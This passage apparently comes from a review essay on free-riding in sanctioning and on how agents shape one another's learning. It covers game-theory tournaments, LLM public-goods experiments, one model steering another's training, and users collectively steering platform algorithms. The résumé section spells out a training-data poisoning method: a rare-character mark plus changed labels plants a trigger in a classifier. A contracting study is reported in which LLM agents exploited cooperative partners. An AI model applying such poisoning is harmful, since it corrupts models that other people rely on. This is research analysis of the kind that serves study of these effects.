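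Lee and colleagues' tournament is more informative, because it paired shapers that had trained separately. One of its games was chicken, in which both players earn 3 if both give way and 0 if neither does. If only one gives way, it earns 1 and the other earns 4. The table shows average rewards per round, in the order the agents in each pair are named. The LOLA agent had to estimate its opponent's strategy from the opponent's actions, and DUOS played chicken with the rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma.

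| Pair | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| DUOS and DUOS | 2.93 each | 2.92 each |
| DUOS and LOLA | 2.58 and 2.76 | 2.44 and 2.54 |
| DUOS and SHAPER | 1.93 and 2.13 | 0.07 and 0.27 |
| DUOS and M-FOS | 1.73 and 2.00 | 0.11 and 0.30 |
| M-FOS and SHAPER | 1.42 and 1.35 | 0.06 and 0.26 |
| M-FOS and a naive learner | 3.88 and 1.08 | 3.91 and 0.98 |

Two shapers can do much worse together than either does with a naive learner. In chicken, M-FOS and SHAPER almost never gave way and earned close to nothing. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because both had trained only against naive learners, which do give way.

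Chicken has the same structure as case (a) of the worked model. The tournament had no third agent to shape, so it is only indirect evidence about that case. But if two shapers behaved the same way in a group, each might wait for the other to teach the learners, even though either would teach them if it were the only shaper.

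## Language-model agents that can pay to sanction

Language-model agents can influence each other through their prompts or through training. In most group experiments, the models aren't trained during play. Each agent reads a record of earlier rounds in its prompt, so a fine or reward can change its behaviour only while that record is there. In shaping, one model's play affects how training adjusts another model's parameters, and the change outlasts the game. Experiments have shown that language models will pay to reward and punish, and that a small model can learn to steer another's training. The evidence that agents leave one another to pay for sanctions is much weaker, and none of the experiments below tests free-riding between shapers.

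### Rewards and fines in groups of seven

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapts a public goods experiment on humans to language-model agents. Seven copies of the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens, joined one of two institutions, and chose how much to contribute to its pot. The experimenters multiplied each pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among that institution's members. Each agent also received another 20 tokens. Members of the sanctioning institution could spend these to reward or fine one another, and each token spent either gave the target 1 token or took away 3. Members of the sanction-free institution kept theirs. Each agent would earn 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed fully and nobody fined anyone, and 40 if nobody contributed or sanctioned.

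| Model | Average contribution | Rounds in sanctioning institution | Punishments per reward | Average payoff | Tokens spent on fines (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 41.4 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 45.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 48.1 | 0.0 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 37.0 | 2.6 |
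| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 | 1.3 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 43.7 | 0.5 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 43.5 | 0.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 39.8 | 0.9 |

The last column is a rough calculation, per agent and round, from the published averages. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, but each token spent on fines reduces the two agents' combined payoff by 4 tokens. The average payoff is therefore 40 + 0.6 × the average contribution − 4 × the average spending on fines.

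The bottom five rows are reasoning models, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem at length before answering. They contributed less than the four ordinary models. In 69% of cases, o1-mini contributed a quarter of its tokens or less, which none of the ordinary models did. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran each model five times, except o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini, which they ran once each. All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the gap may not hold for current models.

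Every model rewarded more than it punished, whereas people in the original experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward and contributed 18.3 tokens on average. Avoiding fines helped GPT-4o earn the most, even though it contributed less than the other ordinary models. The high-effort o3-mini agents earned less than the 40 tokens they would have had if nobody had contributed or sanctioned, mostly because of fines. Declining to fine others in that group would therefore not have been free-riding.

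### Did contributors leave the rewards to others?

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues mention the second-order problem, but their main results are averages for each model and don't break spending down by agent. These averages don't directly show whether some contributors left the sanctioning to others.

The design gives agents a strong reason to withhold rewards. Suppose seven agents each give one reward to each of the other six. Everyone spends 6 tokens and gets 6 back. An agent that stops giving saves 6 and still receives 6. The others can't single it out later, because the experimenters reshuffled the agents' labels every round.

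Llama agents apparently did not keep their tokens and leave others to pay for sanctions. If the ratio of punishments to rewards is measured in tokens, the average Llama agent spent 1.1 tokens on fines and about 18 on rewards in each round. Each agent had only 20 to spend, so very few could have been leaving the spending to others. The same calculation gives about 14 tokens of rewards for DeepSeek-V3, though both estimates are sensitive to rounding because the ratios are so small. For the other models, average spending was low enough that some agents could have spent nothing on sanctions.

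The agents' explanations also support this conclusion. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the reasons agents gave for their decisions. Agents from the ordinary models mentioned free-riding in 2.1% of their explanations for rewarding or punishing, and mentioned avoiding retaliation in 30.8%. By comparison, o1-mini mentioned free-riding in 28.3% of its explanations for how much it contributed. A model's stated reason may differ from what produced its choice, so this is only supporting evidence.

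The reasoning models often chose the sanction-free institution, but this is not second-order free-riding either. Each institution had its own pot, so an agent that left the sanctioning institution also lost the benefit of cooperation there. A second-order free-rider would have joined the sanctioning institution, contributed, and kept its other 20 tokens.

### Fines that don't help

Punishment often made language-model groups less cooperative. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Four agents played ten rounds with 20 tokens each, and every token put in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to each agent. In one condition, agents could then spend a token to take 3 from another agent. In human groups, this option had raised final contributions by about 12 tokens. In the Qwen groups, it lowered them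 by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on the model's size.

This may be partly because agents fined the wrong targets. At three of the six model sizes, higher contributors clearly received more punishment. Only the 32-billion-parameter model tended to punish low contributors. Teo treats this as tentative because the pattern changed with the prompt's wording. The software also recorded a fine of zero whenever it couldn't read an agent's answer, so the agents may have punished more than it recorded.

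Teo also found almost no retaliation. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12. But the punishment prompt printed in the appendix lists only the current round's contributions. An agent that read only this prompt didn't know about earlier fines, so it could not have retaliated even if the model was inclined to.

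More recent models do retaliate when they have the information. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) studies contracts between a customer and a supplier, using models that include Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol. Agents responded in kind to a partner's defection in 89.5–100% of the relevant games. They also exploited cooperative partners, with suppliers defecting in up to 42% of games. However, like the two-player shaping experiments, these games had no bystanders.

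Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran nearly the same public goods game with a wider range of small open models, including Qwen3, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral. Of the nine models that allowed a comparison, four contributed less in the final round when they could punish, by as much as 53% of the endowment. The models that spent the most on punishment also had the largest drops, but falling contributions could have been either a cause or a result of the spending.

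Agents bought punishment in a median of 97% of runs, so they were generally willing to pay for it. Two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, never punished. Qwen3-8B agents contributed everything even without the option to punish, so they had nothing to gain from punishing. Qwen3-14B agents all contributed exactly half. Punishment might have helped there, but since no agent paid for it, none was free-riding on another's punishment.

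### A market in which agents could sanction cheats

Ng and Shen (2026) make the most direct claim that language models free-ride on each other's sanctions, in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*. They simulated a market of 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents, each of which produced one of three goods and needed the other two. An agent could cheat by accepting goods without delivering its own. They instructed every agent to maximise its own utility and told it that it had no obligation to cooperate.

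Ng and Shen compared eight sets of rules over 200 rounds and added agents programmed to cheat from round 51. Under one set, an agent could anonymously give up 1 unit of utility to take 3 from another, and the market then announced the sanction to everyone. Honest agents averaged 685 under these rules, the lowest result of the eight, compared with 1,209 under communication alone. Ng and Shen conclude that each agent left sanctioning to the others.

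Ng and Shen's figures don't fit this explanation well. In the first 50 rounds, before any cheats arrived, agents that could sanction earned 189, and agents that could only communicate earned 318. If agents had all waited for others to sanction, nobody would have paid anything and the two results should have been similar. Too much sanctioning would explain the gap better. Each unit spent destroys 4 units in total, so average spending of about 0.65 units per agent per round would account for the whole gap. The option to sanction might also have discouraged trade. The difference could also be chance, because they ran each set of rules only once. A count of who sanctioned whom would help settle the question.

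### Punishing agents that don't punish

Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, simulated a remedy for second-order free-riding. Eight Llama-3-70B agents met for meals in groups of four and split the bill. Ordering the cheap meal counted as cooperating and ordering the expensive one as defecting. The prompt gave each agent one of four strategies, based on Boyd and Richerson's 1992 model:

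- Punishers cooperate and punish defectors.
- Easy-going cooperators cooperate but never punish, which makes them second-order free-riders.
- Reluctant cooperators defect until someone punishes them, and cooperate from then on.
- Moralists cooperate and punish both defectors and agents that fail to punish.

After each meal, an agent compared its payoff with that of another agent chosen at random. If the other agent's payoff was higher by d, the first agent copied the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)). A difference of 2, for example, gave an 88% chance of copying.

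In six simulations of ten meals each, the outcome depended on the size of the fines. When the language model could set the fines, reluctant cooperators took over. When punishing cost 1 and took 3 or 6 from the target, moralists, sometimes alongside punishers, displaced all other types. This agrees with the theory that punishing non-punishers can protect punishment. However, each simulation began with only one easy-going cooperator, which could have disappeared by chance.

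The language models also did not choose whether to free-ride. The prompt specified whom to punish, and the formula determined when the models changed strategy. The simulations by Warnakulasuriya and colleagues therefore show that Llama-3-70B can follow a rule about punishing non-punishers, but not that it would adopt one.

When agents choose the rules themselves, they may avoid peer punishment altogether. *Internal vs. External* (2026) describes 30 runs in which agents discussed what rules their group should have. They often proposed penalties, but always for an overseer or the simulation to impose. No group proposed that members pay to punish each other, although a separate automated process for evolving rules did produce such a rule. As with the institution in Nguyen and colleagues' model, somebody would still have to fund the overseer.

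*When Agents Lie* (2026) puts newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama-4-Maverick) into repeated games that include a public goods game and a volunteer's dilemma. Adding costly sanctions to such games and recording each agent's spending would directly test whether these models contribute while leaving enforcement to others.

### Steering another model's training

In the experiments by Garcia Segura and colleagues, two copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google, played games of 20 rounds. The training schedule followed M-FOS and SHAPER, with the learner updating after every game and the shaper after every five games. Instead of SHAPER's network memory, the shaper had a prompt containing the last round's result and a running count of all outcomes so far. The shaper had no access to the learner's parameters.

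The shaper averaged 3.96 in the prisoner's dilemma and the learner 0.10 (see the table in the first section). During training, the shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it steady at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and finally reduced it further. In chicken, where a collision costs each player 5, the shaper averaged 2.98 and the learner 1.01. Two naive learners also avoided collisions, but either could end up with the better role. In matching pennies, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the shaper won almost every round. Shaping did not produce a public good in any of these three games, since the learner ended up worse off or, in chicken, in the worse of two roles.

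To check whether the shaper was benefiting only from the extra information in its prompt, Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two naive learners a similar count of outcomes, which restarted with each game. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players still ended up defecting. In chicken, the result depended on which letters stood for the other player's two actions. The better-informed learner averaged 2.60 against 1.38 with the original letters, but 1.00 against 3.00 with different ones, which changed how the other player played at the start. The shaper scored close to 3 with several choices of letters, so its success came from training across the learner's updates.

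These experiments show that one language model can shape another, at least for a small model that answers with a single letter. But each game had only one shaper. Two shapers trained this way might both refuse to swerve in chicken, as M-FOS and SHAPER did, and each would then lose 5 a round.

The shaper can also make both players better off. In the stag hunt, two naive learners settled on the worse outcome in 90% of runs, while a shaper and a learner reached the better one every time. In the modified prisoner's dilemma from the second section, where mutual cooperation gave the shaper 6 instead of 3, the shaper averaged 5.88 and the learner 2.86, compared with 1 each for two naive learners.

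Garcia Segura and colleagues also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs. The sum is 6 if both cooperate, 4 if one does and 2 if neither does, so the shaper does better by cooperating whatever the learner does. The learner then gains by defecting, so in equilibrium the shaper cooperates and the learner exploits it. A far-sighted shaper might still withhold cooperation for a while, because getting the learner to cooperate would raise the sum from 4 to 6. But each round of mutual defection would lower the sum from 4 to 2, so even a shaper that values everyone's reward equally has to accept a temporary loss to teach the learner to cooperate.

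## Users who steer a platform's learning algorithm together

Platforms such as job sites and music services train their models on user data, so users can influence a model by changing their data. One user among millions has almost no effect, but a group making the same change can have a large one. Researchers call this algorithmic collective action. It is a form of joint shaping because many people follow a common plan to steer one learner. The platform's model is a naive learner because training fits it to the data as if nobody had changed the data to influence it.

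### How a small group can steer a large model

*Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard model. A fraction α of users form a collective and agree on a rule, called a strategy, for changing their own data. The platform then trains on the mixture of changed and unchanged data. Success, S(α), is the share of cases in which the trained model does what the collective wants. The critical mass is the smallest α that achieves a chosen level of success.

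In the experiments, the model predicts freelancers' skills from their résumés. The collective wants it to predict a particular skill for any résumé that carries an inconspicuous mark. Each member inserts the mark, an unusual character, every 20 words and changes the label on their résumé to the target skill. An ideal classifier predicts whichever label was most common among similar résumés in training, so the collective only has to outnumber the other résumés that carry the mark, and there may be very few of those.

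Let ξ be the share of unchanged résumés that carry the mark by chance, and let Δ measure how strongly those résumés favour some other label, from 0 to 1. For an ideal classifier, the guarantee that Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) restate in *Sync or Sink* becomes

S(α) ≥ 1 − ξ·Δ·(1 − α)/α.

Hardt and colleagues trained their models on 25,000 résumés. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan, Karahalios and colleagues, 2025) used the same data and tested some characters that occurred fewer than 30 times in it. For such a character, ξ is at most 0.12% (30/25,000). Even in the worst case, where Δ is 1, a collective of 125 members (0.5% of the data) is guaranteed 76% success, and one of 300 members (1.2%) is guaranteed 90%. In the experiments by Hardt and colleagues, the collective used a mark that appeared nowhere else in the data, and fewer than 125 altered résumés were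 enough for consistent success. By contrast, the alliances in the seven-player repeated game needed five members for full control.

Members who could change only their text had less influence. They had to mark about 10% of the résumés that already had the target skill, which was 1–5% of all résumés depending on the skill. The model then included the skill among its predictions but did not consistently rank it first.

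### Who pays and who gains

Members have to change their own data. Inserting a character takes almost no effort, but Hardt and colleagues note that changing a label can be difficult or expensive. Anyone who uses the mark can benefit. A freelancer who left their résumé unchanged during training could add the mark afterwards and get the same prediction. Keeping the mark secret would prevent this, much as excluding defectors protects contributors in Sasaki and Uchida's model.

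Other collectives can't keep the benefit to themselves. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, simulated fans who promote an artist by each adding one song to a playlist of their own. They trained a recommendation model from the streaming service Deezer on Spotify playlists. A collective with as few as 60 playlists could get the song recommended up to 25 times as often as its share of the training playlists would suggest, while members' own recommendations stayed largely the same. The extra exposure benefits the artist and all the artist's fans, including those who changed nothing. Other artists lost some recommendations, but the losses were spread widely.

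Sometimes the users who steer the algorithm are not the ones who benefit. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025) analyses a platform that learns too little about a minority's tastes and recommends popular items to everyone. Some majority users can correct this by giving a niche item more attention than they think it deserves. They must do this enough for the platform to detect the minority's preferences, but not so much that it mistakes them for minority users. The minority then gets better recommendations, and nobody else's get worse.

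Fedorova and colleagues conclude that majority users have an incentive to do this if they care even slightly about the minority. But they compare a successful collective with no collective, and a user who expects enough others to take part could leave the work to them. Even so, in their survey of 100 users of recommendation platforms, 32 had deliberately engaged with or avoided content to influence other people's feeds. The survey doesn't show how many would do so if it required a significant sacrifice.

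### What one more member adds

A single member is rarely decisive. In the résumé example, the 126th member raises the guaranteed success rate by about 0.2 percentage points, and the 301st by about 0.03. On a platform with 25 million résumés and the same proportions, each member's effect would be a thousand times smaller.

The total effect on users, however, is about the same on both platforms. If everyone used the mark, a 0.2-point increase would help about 48 of the 25,000 freelancers. On the larger platform, a thousandth of that increase would help about 48 of the 25 million. Someone who cares about all users therefore has as much reason to join on a large platform as on a small one, while someone who counts only their own gain has almost none.

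Hardt and colleagues also give a simple condition for joining. Suppose that joining costs c, members get a benefit of S(α), and non-members get a fraction γ of that benefit. Joining then pays if

(1 − γ)·S(α) > c.

If c is 0.3 and non-members get half of the benefit, joining is worthwhile once success exceeds 60%. In the résumé example, the guarantee reaches that level at 75 members. As in a stag hunt, nobody gains by joining until membership passes this number, and then everybody does. An organiser could start the collective by paying the first 75 members up to 0.3 each, after which it would sustain itself.

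This works only because members get something that non-members don't. If non-members got 80% of the benefit, joining would be worthwhile only if success exceeded 150%, which is impossible. If they got all of it, as with a pure public good, joining would never be worth any sacrifice, however large and successful the collective was.

### Drivers who decline low-paid orders

In 2019, drivers for DoorDash, an American food delivery service, started a campaign called #DeclineNow. They believed the platform offered a declined order to another driver for slightly more money, so they agreed to decline orders that paid less than $7. A driver who declines gives up a job, and the next driver gets the higher offer.

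Researchers later modelled the campaign. In their model, one order arrives every minute and goes to a random free driver. It pays $4 at first and $0.25 more each time a driver declines it. A delivery takes 30 minutes and costs the driver $3.60. Members of the campaign decline offers below $7, and everyone else accepts any offer.

If there are no more than 30 drivers, all of them stay busy, and no other driver is free to take an order that a member declines. The platform therefore keeps raising its offer to the same member until it reaches $7. Members earn $6 an hour more than non-members, who gain nothing from the campaign, so drivers are better off joining and nobody can free-ride.

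When there are more drivers than the orders require, non-members can take the orders that members decline. A member gets an order only if the platform offers it to members 13 times in a row. The table gives rough long-run hourly earnings after costs, calculated from the model for 100 drivers.

| Drivers in the campaign | Each member | Each non-member |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $0.24 |
| 50 | $0.05 | $1.15 |
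| 75 | $0.95 | $2.54 |
| 100 | $2.04 | – |

All drivers are better off if everyone joins than if nobody does. But a campaign of 50 leaves its members worse off than no campaign, and even when all 100 have joined, a driver who left would earn about $3. The researchers proved that the campaign always raises drivers' average earnings. Joining can also pay when there are too many drivers, if the surplus is small and the campaign is large.

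Members could reduce the surplus by working in shifts. If 50 of the 100 drivers are members and they split into two shifts, 75 drivers work at any time. However, only 25 of those 75 decline low offers, so shifts work best for large campaigns.

Drivers also ran an informal test. Those who accepted every order made $12.41 an hour before expenses, and those who declined low offers made $21.15. Declining low offers can evidently raise a driver's earnings, but real orders differ in their starting pay, so a driver who declines a bad order may simply get a better one next. The test does not measure how much drivers gained from one another's refusals.

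The platform in this model follows a fixed rule and does not learn, so declining orders is not shaping in the strict sense. The model is still the most direct analysis here of whether users would help steer an algorithm or leave it to others.

### When separate collectives help or hinder each other

Several collectives may try to steer the same model. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) derives what each can be sure of achieving. Suppose four collectives each control 10% of the data. If they all use the same mark for the same label, they are as strong as one collective with 40%. If they use unrelated marks, each is only as strong as its own 10%. If they use the same mark for different labels, they cancel each other out and none has any guarantee of success.

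Only collectives that use the same mark for the same label can free-ride on each other. Suppose two collectives of 150 freelancers in the résumé example use the same mark and label. Together they are guaranteed 90% success. If one does nothing, the other still achieves at least 80%, and both benefit. The inactive collective saves all its effort and gives up about ten percentage points of success.

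An earlier analysis, *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), did not capture this. In its formula, two collectives with the same target don't interfere with each other, but neither collective's members add to the other's strength.

Collectives can also interfere with each other by accident. Karan and colleagues tested pairs of collectives that marked résumés with different characters and wanted different labels. In one pair, each collective succeeded nearly 100% of the time alone but as little as 25% of the time when both acted, because the software that converts text into units for the model treated the two characters as identical. Another pair, with more common characters, helped each other when few people took part. When both collectives wanted the same label, using different characters caused no noticeable loss.

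They found a similar pattern with film recommendations. Two collectives that promoted different films helped each other, but a collective that promoted films and one that demoted others hindered each other, even when their members had very different tastes. A collective therefore can't always tell in advance whether another's effort will help it.

Members who follow instructions badly can do more harm than those who stay out. In the *Sync or Sink* experiments, Karan and colleagues had some members insert the wrong character and choose a random label. A collective with 0.25% of the 20,000 training résumés and 10% of its members making mistakes did better than one with 0.5% of the résumés and 40% making mistakes. The smaller collective had about 45 correct résumés and the larger one had 60, so the larger one's 40 faulty résumés must have weakened the signal. An organiser may therefore gain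 more from training existing members than from recruiting new ones.

### How far the comparison with shaping goes

In the social dilemmas of the earlier sections, the shaped learners are members of the group, and the public good is their cooperation. A platform's model is not a player in the users' dilemma, so the only contribution that matters is the users' effort to steer it. Users who leave this effort to others are free-riding on shaping, but the problem has the structure of an ordinary, first-order public goods problem.

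In the model by Fedorova and colleagues, the platform's owner gains from the collective's efforts, whether the owner values accurate recommendations or more user activity. An owner that objects to such efforts can change how the algorithm learns. One option is differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one person's data can affect the algorithm and can make collectives less effective. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) studies collective action under this kind of training.

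Users also often have organisers, while the shapers in most of the earlier experiments had to coordinate through play or training. *Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (2024), a study of fan groups, follows Olson in arguing that effective collective action needs an organisation to provide incentives, structure or leadership. For the playlist collective, organising includes building an app or online service to count the songs in members' playlists, because Baumann and Mendler-Dünner found that putting the song in the same position in every playlist was largely ineffective. This work resembles what Yamagishi called instrumental cooperation. The second-order free-rider problem can return here, because every member benefits from the organising but only a few people do it.

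The experiments with résumés and playlists don't test either problem, because the experimenters chose the collective's members at random and changed their data for them. Nobody had to decide whether to join or who would organise the others.
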